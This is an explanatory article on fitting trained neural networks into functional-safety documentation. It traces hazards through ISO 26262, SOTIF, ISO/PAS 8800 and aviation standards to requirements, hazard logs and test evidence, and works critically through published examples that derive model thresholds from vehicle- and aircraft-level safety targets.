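# Writing a trained model's behaviour into safety requirements, hazard records and test evidence

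## What safety standards ask for and what a trained model offers

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as brakes, flight controls and battery chargers. Its standards require manufacturers to document what the equipment must do, how it can fail and what shows that it does its job. An assessor reads these documents and accepts or rejects the product. The discipline originally focused on hardware that breaks at random. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, the focus moved to systematic failures once manufacturers began to build safety functions in software. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing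 process or the operating procedures.

A neural network fits these arrangements badly. Training sets its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes a design from which the usual documents could be derived. Manufacturers of cars, aircraft and medical devices nevertheless use networks in safety-related functions, and assessors still expect the documents.

### One line of code and its paperwork

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes an ordinary safety assessment in eight steps, which run from hazard analysis and risk assessment through mitigations, safety requirements and design to verification, monitoring in service and certification. A small function, such as estimating how full an electric car's battery is, is enough to show what documents these steps produce. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025)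 describes a traditional and a learned version of this estimator. A wrong estimate can let the car overcharge the battery, which heats the cells, breaks down the electrolyte and in extreme cases starts thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

The work begins with the hazard, a state or event of the whole system that can lead to harm. Here the car keeps charging a full battery, and gas from the cells enters the passenger compartment. Skoglund and colleagues treat this as the most severe hazard and tie it to an estimate that is too low. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate such an event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*,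 reproduce the table that converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with "QM" (quality management) for events that need no special safety measures under the standard. The charging hazard gets ASIL C because the injuries are life-threatening (S3), there is a medium probability that somebody is in the car while it charges (E3), and that person has no way to intervene (C3). With high exposure (E4), it would get ASIL D.

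From the hazard the engineers derive a safety requirement, a checkable statement of what the component must do: during charging, the reported charge shall never lie more than 3 percentage points below the true charge. The designer chooses coulomb counting, which adds up the current that flows into and out of the battery, and a programmer turns the design into one line:

`charge = charge + current * time_step / capacity`

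A reviewer can find the danger by reading the requirement next to this line. Batteries lose capacity with age. Suppose `capacity` keeps its factory value after the battery's real capacity has fallen to 80% of it. Charging from a true 20% to a true 90% then adds only 56 points to the estimate instead of 70, so the car reports 76%, which is 14 points too low, the dangerous direction. The designer adds a rule that the car must re-measure the battery's capacity, a tester charges an aged battery on the bench, and a safety engineer enters the cause, the rule and the test result in the hazard log. Each item includes the identifier of the item it addresses, and engineers call these recorded links traceability.

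| Document | In the battery example | Who reads it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Overcharging, gas in the passenger compartment, ASIL C | Vehicle designers, to decide how much rigour the function needs |
| Safety requirement | Never more than 3 points too low during charging | Programmers, who build to it, and testers, who check against it |
| Design | Count the current; re-measure capacity as the battery ages | Programmers and reviewers, to find mistakes before the code exists |
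| Code | The line above | Reviewers, to confirm that it does what the design prescribes and nothing else |
| Test record | Aged battery, charged from 20% to 90%, error 1 point, pass | Safety engineers, to confirm that the control works |
| Hazard log entry | Hazard, cause (outdated capacity value), severity, likelihood, control, test, status | The safety manager, and later anyone who changes the product or investigates an accident |
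| Safety case | An argument that overcharging is acceptably unlikely, with the other documents as evidence | An independent assessor or regulator, to decide |

Safety standards require documentation even for individual components. ISO 26262 calls for a specification of the software safety requirements, verification of each software unit, integration tests and tests of the software on its target hardware, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes in its review of the road-vehicle standards.

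### What training puts in place of the design

Now let a network make the estimate. The engineers collect records of voltage, current and temperature, each with the true charge as a laboratory instrument measured it. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs lie from the true values. A common choice is the mean squared error:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)²

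Here xᵢ is one record, yᵢ is the true charge for that record, N is the number of records, f is the network's output, and w is the network's weights, of which there may be thousands or millions. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to lower L. When it stops, the file of weights replaces the design and the line of code.

The safety requirement does not appear in the data, the loss or the weights. The squared error penalises an estimate 3 points too high as much as one 3 points too low, although only the low one can overcharge the battery. The loss also averages the error over all records. If 99 records in 100 come from newer batteries with an error of 1 point, and one in 100 from an aged battery with an error of 14, the mean squared error is 2.95 and its square root about 1.7 points. A team that looked only at this figure would think the model well inside the 3-point limit,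 while owners of old cars would still face the hazard. The National Academies report that learning methods generally favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones. Engineers can weight the loss to penalise dangerous errors more heavily. This may well improve the network, but they would still have no written statement of what it does with an aged battery.

The closest thing a trained model has to a specification is its training set. The National Academies observe that this set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that for an input between two training examples, the network's response should lie between the two correct responses. ISO/IEC list the "non-existence of an a priori specification" first among the problems of verifying such systems.

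In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aerospace industry, formed a joint committee on AI. The committee set out its concerns in a 61-page statement, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and restated the core of them in a briefing to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). According to the briefing, people design conventional software for other people to read and audit, and its source code traces back to functional requirements. The design of a learned model, by contrast, is "not directly understandable by humans", and the low-level design that the machine develops does not trace directly to functional needs.

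A reviewer who cannot understand the model cannot find the outdated capacity value by reading the file. The loss of traceability is a separate problem, because an engineer who cannot identify the weights that handle ageing cannot correct that behaviour alone or show that the file contains nothing superfluous.

Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute, is also of little use for testing a neural network, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. In ordinary software, a branch that no test reaches means that a test is missing or that the code does something nobody asked for. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage without showing whether either problem exists. The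 paper adds that engineers train the network on powerful computers but run it on a small one in the aircraft, so somebody has to show that the two versions behave alike, a problem that hand-written programs rarely have in this form.

Much of the chain from hazard to test stays the same. The hazard is the same whether a person or a training algorithm produced the estimator, the 3-point limit still applies, and testers can still charge an aged battery and check the estimate. The hazard log and the safety case also serve the same purpose. But a trained model lacks the readable steps between requirement and test, so the evidence they provided has to come from test results and from records of the data and the training. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift in safety focus from the implementation to the data and tooling.

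Collins Aerospace has been through the exercise with the FAA, for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. As Bezzecchi and colleagues recount, the company began with a white paper on three matters:

- the network's architecture and its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work;
- the training data, how the company collected and curated them, and the training procedure;
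- test results against the requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA approved the agreed method in an issue paper, which it uses to settle novel certification questions case by case. The stakes were deliberately low. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is rated design assurance level (DAL) D on aviation's scale of required rigour, which runs from A (failure is catastrophic) to E (failure has no safety effect). The case shows that a regulator can accept such documents, but it is weak evidence about what a regulator would accept for a function that acts on its own.

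Engineers can also try to assign the whole safety requirement to something other than the network. In the design that Skoglund and colleagues examine, a simple conventional monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks the network's estimate before thermal runaway can start. Ordinary documents are enough for the monitor. If the monitor doesn't catch every dangerous failure, the network keeps part of the safety requirement and needs documents of its own. Voltage and temperature make this kind of check possible for a battery, but a simple program that could check a camera's pedestrian detection is much harder to find.

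### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The older standards assume that danger comes from something broken or badly made. A voltage sensor stuck at one reading, a corrupted weight in memory and a programming mistake are all faults. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what a component can do even when everything in it works as intended. The network that underestimates aged batteries may have no fault. Its memory can be intact and its software can multiply the weights correctly, but it was trained on data from too few old batteries. The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, in this case an old battery on the charger.

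The border is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the data plan called for aged batteries and somebody left them out, the same trained network is the product of a systematic development fault. An engineer who finds the error in testing often cannot tell which kind of error it is until they know the root cause.

ISO 26262 deals with faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, deals with functional insufficiencies. These are either gaps in the specification, at the level of the vehicle or its electronic elements, or inadequate performance by those elements. According to Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering firm, ISO 26262 concerns whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, while ISO 21448 concerns whether that function is safe enough.

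ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address its functional insufficiencies. It also covers functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings through sensors and processing algorithms. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. Skoglund and colleagues therefore use only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for the battery estimator. A conventional program that prepares the network's inputs stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system.

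A function with a low rating for faults can still be hazardous because of insufficiencies. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard was that the feature switches on where it should not. Their fault analysis gave the function the lowest rating, QM, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis of the same feature found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, which a perception network can cause without any fault by mistaking an unsuitable road for a suitable one. In such a case, ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk to be assessed further. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the example that this risk was too high, and derived a new requirement for diverse means of sensing whether the car is within its permitted domain. They did not measure the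 actual risk, but the example shows that a team that stopped at the QM rating would have written no safety requirement for the network.

### The documents that ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO calls the documents and other outputs that a standard requires "work products". Nine clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 end with a list of them. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for hand-written software.

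| Subclause | Subject of the clause | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | AI safety management | Safety plan |
| 8.8 | Assurance arguments for AI systems | Safety case |
| 9.6 | Derivation of AI safety requirements | Safety requirement |
| 10.6 | Selection of AI technologies, architectural and development measures | Design |
| 11.5 | Data-related considerations | None |
| 12.6 | Verification and validation of the AI system | Test records |
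| 13.5 | Safety analysis of AI systems | Causes and controls in the hazard log |
| 14.9 | Measures during operation | Upkeep of the hazard log and safety case |
| 15.7 | Confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools | Checks on compilers and other tools |

Clause 11 is the main new part of the standard. It gives a dataset the kind of life cycle engineers normally give software, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of the standard, with sections on the work products for the safety requirements allocated to an AI system and for the system's design.

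ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. ISO also says that the variety of applications and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptably low, so each project has to build its own argument. The standard assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and target metrics for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* concludes that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but may call on the driver to take over.

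### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The set of standards for road vehicles is complete but recent. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, published in 2018, and ISO/PAS 8800 is in its first, published in December 2024. ISO abandoned a proposed second part of ISO/PAS 8800 on 16 March 2026. A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation, and ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* lists it as the replacement for the 2022 text.

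Aviation still has no finished standard. The joint committee's document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, is a draft whose target date keeps slipping. In mid-2025 EUROCAE gave the target as 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's current *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

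The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. It will apply to functions up to DAL C, but not to those that the hazard assessment rates DAL A or B. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, is left to a later issue. The draft's sources include AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing the safety of learned components.

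Regulators have reservations about the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worried mainly about the timetable, because its own rules depend on the standard. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The objection has merit, since a disciplined process is good evidence for hand-written code partly because reviewers can read the resulting code, and they cannot read a file of weights in the same way.

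EASA has meanwhile proposed its first AI rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that responses were still outstanding in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. In June EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 leaves out. In the same month a final report on airborne systems, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

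ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies across industries, has been available since January 2024. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, and it notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI outright. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. DIN, the German standards body, still lists Part 1 as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence*. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which collects examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

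Whichever of these documents applies, an engineer with a trained model has to do three things. The first is to turn each hazard into a requirement. For example, the hazard of gas in the passenger compartment becomes a limit on how far, how often and in which conditions the network may underestimate the charge. The second is to turn the wrong estimates from a test run into entries in the hazard log. Each entry has to describe a failure, such as underestimation on aged batteries in the cold, with its effect and its control. Whether an entry can also include a failure rate is disputed. The third is to turn results into evidence, so that an assessor can judge how much of the requirement is supported by 10,000 passed tests or a mathematical proof.

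## Deriving a model requirement from a hazard

Few published examples trace a hazard to a number that a model must meet. After surveying the literature, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) concluded in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that "little work has been done" to derive requirements for ML components systematically and link them to the system level. (An ML component is the part of a system that contains one or more trained models, with their pre- and post-processing.) Their conclusion is the judgement of two specialists, not a count of papers. One method they reviewed uses a matrix to show which elements of six system models are related, but gives no reasons for the links. AMLAS, from their own university, explains what engineers have to demonstrate but not how to write the requirement.

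Later that year, the same two researchers and four colleagues published their own example, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). It starts with the hazard of a car leaving its lane and ends with four thresholds for a neural network. They call it the first detailed case study of its kind. The paper gives the numbers at each level, so outside readers can check how one leads to the next.

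### From lane departure to four thresholds

The system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
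| Perception | An error of over 0.66 m in sideways position lasts for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted probability of a violation is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Limits on position error, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error below 0.66 m |

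Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The component may go no more than about 94 frames without a detection, which matches the tracker's 0.94 seconds if the camera takes 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 m.

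At the upper levels, the 0.66 m figure comes from the geometry of the safe drivable area, and the failure probabilities come from a risk budget and published failure rates for vehicle components. At the component level, the team considered how each kind of error would move the estimated lane centre. A false marking closer to the car than the real one is more dangerous than one further away. Detections shorter than 30 cm don't count as markings, which excludes debris and scraps of worn paint. Correctly detecting no markings can also be a problem, because the tracker then has no markings to use.

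### Why an ordinary requirement sentence fails

Engineers often write requirements in the form "when X, the system shall Y". For the lane detector, such a requirement might be that it sends the positions of the markings to the tracker whenever markings are visible. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a single missed frame in a year of driving would violate it even though the car's motion would not change. It is also too lax, because a network that placed every marking a metre too far to the left would comply.

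Shahbeigi and colleagues replace the sentence with a template with eight slots. The examples on the right are illustrative and use the figures from the perception requirement.

| Slot | Content | Lane example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain (ODD) where the requirement applies | Motorway in sunshine |
| Condition | The circumstance that makes it apply | Markings are present |
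| Metric | A measurable quantity tied to the model's output | Sideways position error |
| Relation | The comparison | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | The threshold | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of inputs over which to judge the metric | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may violate the requirement | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
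| Confidence | How firmly the requirement must hold | At least 90% |

The input number may be the most useful addition, because 1.43 seconds of bad frames may be harmful even though a single bad frame is not. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) included the same idea before the York template did, in a formal requirement that localisation errors should not be "too large for too long". The template adds a probability and a confidence. The definition of confidence still needs refining, because it mixes the share of time for which a condition must hold with uncertainty about the requirement itself. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave that work to a later paper.

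Engineers use the context slot to express robustness, meaning that performance holds as conditions vary. They write the performance requirements for one part of the operational design domain (ODD), such as sunny weather, then add rain and other variations until the parts together cover everything that affects the model. They leave out irrelevant attributes, such as air temperature, but record the omission.

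The four model-level thresholds no longer follow the template. "Recall above 0.910", for example, has no number of inputs, probability of failure or confidence level. The requirement stops including time once it reaches the network's developer.

### Checking the thresholds

An accuracy of 0.889 allows an error rate of 0.111. If each frame failed independently of the others, the chance of 143 failures in a row would be 0.111¹⁴³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷. By the same calculation, a network that got 80% of its frames wrong would still meet the perception limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but nobody would accept it. The difficulty is that errors are correlated. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next.

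Shahbeigi and colleagues address this with a growth model. They assume an initial failure rate P that grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and they require the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that P must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973, but they don't print the formula. One reading reproduces the figure. Let the first frame fail with probability P, the second with 1.05 P, the third with 1.05² P and so on, and multiply all 143 terms:

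P¹⁴³ · 1.05^(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 142) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P ≈ 0.027

On this reading, however, the later terms are too large to be probabilities. The 76th is already greater than 1, and the last is more than 27. If the terms are capped at 1, the same model allows an initial error rate of about 0.24, or an accuracy of only 0.76.

The target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also unexplained. An hour of driving contains about 2,500 windows of 143 frames, so if the target applies to one window, the hourly failure probability could reach 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 300 times the perception budget.

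Shahbeigi and colleagues lower the threshold from the calculated 0.973 to 0.889 after balancing that figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This allows about four times as many errors. The mitigations may well be real, since the tracker can bridge short gaps, but the published text gives no figure for how much each one helps. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the step from 0.973 to 0.889, and an assessor would be right to ask for the missing calculation.

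The recall and precision thresholds have similar problems. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive them from two constraints. Wrong frames may make up at most 0.027 of the total, and frames without a detection may make up at most 0.798. The second figure is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which assumes independent frames after all. Together the constraints permit a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87, so the published thresholds of 0.910 and 0.995 must depend on some further choice. The published thresholds also don't guarantee that the first constraint is met. On a road where markings are always present, a network that just meets both thresholds would be wrong in about 9% of frames, more than three times the 2.7% limit. Its accuracy would still be at least 0.905, which makes the accuracy threshold of 0.889 redundant.

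The mean squared error requirement has the wrong unit. Its limit is given as 0.66 m, but squared error is measured in square metres. Reading the limit as 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 m, which is more than the perception requirement permits. Squaring the intended limit would give 0.44 m², but the requirement would still bound an average, while the perception requirement limits how long a large error may last. If 144 consecutive frames out of 2,880 (about 29 seconds of driving) are 1 m off and the rest are perfect, the mean squared error is 0.05 m². The model easily meets the mean squared error requirement even though the car violates the perception requirement.

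Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that a probabilistic target has limits, because a blind spot or a gap in the data can make the network fail on every frame that triggers it. They say developers must eliminate such failures, and that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and restarts the safety process. The rule is sound, but the accuracy threshold still does not cover the most dangerous errors.

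Their traceability table connects every threshold to the hazard through numbered requirements. But it lacks a satisfaction argument, a written rationale for why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the upper one, which Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend in their survey. Someone who changed the camera's frame rate could use the table to find which thresholds to revisit, but not to recalculate them.

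### Pai's derivation from an aircraft-level target

A calculation that a reader can repeat comes from aviation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in each camera image, and ordinary software decides from a series of images whether to confirm it. The derivation has four steps:

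1. The safety assessment rates a malfunction of the alert as minor, which permits a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this, mainly because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
2. The network has 12 images in which to find the sign. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 m to stop. The system has to work from 85 m, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection.
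3. The software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. Seven or more misses mean no alert.
4. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of no alert.

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai uses this value of p as the upper limit on the generalisation error, the network's expected error rate on inputs it has not seen. For the test, Pai chooses a stricter miss rate of at most 0.1 (a recall of at least 0.9) and calculates a matching sample size. With p = 0.1, the probability of no alert is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit.

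A recall of 0.9 could be enough because of the vote, though it sounds modest for a safety function. The model's requirement depends heavily on the software around it. If a single detection in 12 images were enough to confirm a sign, the network would be allowed to miss the sign in almost half of the images. Such a system would also be more prone to false alarms, which the formula doesn't cover because it assumes that a sign is present. Pai admits that leaving out false alarms and misclassifications makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". An earlier study of the same braking system, which used a different probability distribution and a threshold of 5 detections, arrived at a permitted miss rate of 0.19.

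### When one miss makes the next more likely

Pai also concedes that the images are not independent, since they come from one continuous approach to the sign. Pai responds that the formula only sets the requirement, and that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated data. Pai argues that random misses lie between a perfect network (the best case) and one that always fails (the worst case), and that a network that meets the derived requirements will therefore also meet the safety target.

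This argument fails for the per-image requirement on its own. Suppose that 1 sign in 100 is so faded that the network never finds it, and that the network misses the others in 9% of images. The overall miss rate is 9.9%, which is within the 10% limit, but the alert fails on at least 1 approach in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate. In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in every image or misses it in every image. A miss rate of 10% then gives a failure probability of 10%, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

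Pai's list of requirements provides a remedy by keeping the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole component. A team that tested complete approaches against this limit could catch the faded signs, though it would need a great many approaches. A recall of 0.9 is a useful design target for the network's developers, but it can't replace the requirement on the full sequence.

In *The missing link*, an earlier attempt to connect vehicle safety with model performance, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) start from such sequences and ask which patterns of misperception would cause a crash. In their example, a car travels at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car and detects it with lidar, a laser-based sensor, at 10 frames per second. Their simulations show that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames, can be enough to cause a collision. The tracker keeps the stopped car in its record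 until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, so the detector has to miss it in at least 14 frames before a crash is possible.

They then measured how often an academic detector missed the car ahead, and found rates of 5.2% in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these to 6.7% and 11.0%. They used the binomial formula to calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, weighted by how common crowded scenes are. This gave an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a crash at each encounter with a stopped car. They assumed one encounter every 500 m, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h, so the bound is roughly one crash in 125 hours.

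No manufacturer could use such a detector alone, but the calculation shows where to improve it. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the bound, largely because the test set contained only 67 of them, which made the margin wide. Some of the assumptions are cautious, such as treating every run with 14 misses as a crash, but assuming that misses are independent is not. Salay and colleagues note that this assumption is unsuitable for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in all later frames too.

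They suggest different formulas for different causes. Rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a badly reflecting surface stays on the car for the whole encounter. This is more convincing than a general growth factor of 1.05, because an engineer can investigate and test each cause. However, the team has to know the causes, because one that nobody has thought of will end up in the "ordinary" category, where its errors are treated as independent.

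### Choosing which errors to count

A frame-by-frame error rate does not show how long each gap in detection lasts. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1,000 frames in which a detector misses an object either once for 500 frames or 100 times for 5 frames each. The error rate is 0.5 in both cases. A tracker like the one in the stopped-car example, which loses an object after 9 misses in a row, could keep tracking the object through each 5-frame gap but not through the 500-frame gap.

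Accuracy is also a weak measure when the dangerous case is rare. If a pedestrian appears in 1 image in 100, a detector that never reports anybody is right 99% of the time. Its recall is zero, because it finds none of the pedestrians. But recall gives every pedestrian the same weight, wherever they are.

Mean average precision is the usual score for object detectors. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and lowering the threshold for acceptance usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, AP = ∫ P(R) dR, where P is the precision at recall R. Mean average precision is the mean of these areas over all object classes, such as cars and cyclists. *EPSM* (2025) criticises common detection metrics for neglecting safety-relevant information such as velocity and object type. A detector can therefore raise its score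 by finding more distant parked cars while getting slightly worse at finding people directly in front of the vehicle.

Recall counts every missed pedestrian equally, but distance alone can determine whether a miss is harmless or fatal. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds needs 19 m to stop. If a pedestrian stands in its path 60 m ahead, the detector can miss them for almost 3 seconds and the car can still stop in time. At 20 m, the detector can miss them for less than a tenth of a second. If the pedestrian is on the pavement and stays there, the detector can miss them altogether without consequence.

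Oboril and colleagues therefore call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the planning software, the part that chooses the car's manoeuvres. For a car following another, a dangerous error satisfies

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

They applied a version of this test to 1.4 hours of recorded driving, using a detector with a recall of about 90%. They assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead was standing still and their own car was driving at the speed limit. Only three misses could have led to a severe collision, and these lasted 17 frames in total.

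Several groups have built this distinction into a score. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe missed detections and evaluates only objects that matter for planning. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects that the car could collide with. Its results show that the choice of metric can reverse a ranking, since one entry with a recall of 0.50 has a safety score of 0.47, while another with a recall of 0.35 has a safety score of 0.58.

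A safety score is not a safety requirement, because a score of 0.58 does not indicate how many collisions per hour to expect. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also checks its metric against the collision rate in simulation. Salay and colleagues derive their metrics from the hazard itself, counting only errors that belong to a dangerous pattern. Their approach is closest to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which calls for requirements on the outputs that the safety assessment has identified as safety-related, "not just generic performance measures". However, a metric derived this way depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the manufacturer raises the top speed or changes the tracker, a miss that used to be harmless may become dangerous, and someone has to derive the requirement again.

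Averaging even a well-chosen metric over all conditions can hide poor performance in some of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on a large set of road images and measured a recall of 0.65 for people, both overall and on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. Those 22 cases are too few to give a precise estimate or affect the average. The detector would meet a recall requirement of 0.65 for the whole data set, so engineers need to set and test the requirement separately for fog.

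## Specifying the inputs and the data

A separate recall requirement for people in fog only works if testers agree on what counts as fog and what counts as a person. Engineers can define fog by how many metres ahead a driver can see, but nobody has written a complete definition of a pedestrian, or even of a stop sign that may be dented, covered in stickers or partly hidden by branches. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that engineers use machine learning for such categories precisely because rules capture them only in part. They give "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" as a requirement that can be stated in full, and that engineers can meet with lidar, radar and ordinary code. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be stated in full, because no known list of conditions picks out every pedestrian and nothing else.

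They advise programming whatever engineers can fully specify. A car that only has to avoid hitting things may need no more than the obstacle detector. If it must predict how an obstacle will move, or choose between two collisions, it must distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles.

Salay and Czarnecki weighted the testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends by the strength of the recommendation. By that measure, only about half remain usable without a specification, even if people can read the implementation, while 97% remain usable with a specification even if people can't. Even a partial substitute for the specification is therefore worth having, whether it is an incomplete set of rules, a comparison with people or a carefully specified dataset.

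### Partial specifications

A partial specification is a constraint that every input and its output must satisfy, although it doesn't settle the right output for every input. For a classifier F that answers "yes" or "no" to an image I, it can consist of two kinds of condition:

- sufficient: if I meets the condition, then F(I) = yes
- necessary: if F(I) = yes, then I meets the condition

In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is a pedestrian. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet it. Being under 8 feet (2.4 m) tall is necessary but not sufficient. The network has to learn to classify the figures that neither rule settles. Even these rules hold only "with high likelihood", because a shop-window mannequin also has a head and four limbs. Salay and Czarnecki suggest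 adding constraints from context, such as ruling out figures in shop windows.

Another useful constraint is an invariant, which requires that a change g to the image not alter the answer, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, g might move a pedestrian one pixel to the right or add snow. A tester can add snow to a labelled image and check the answer without labelling anything new. Unlike a dataset, the constraint also covers images that nobody has collected.

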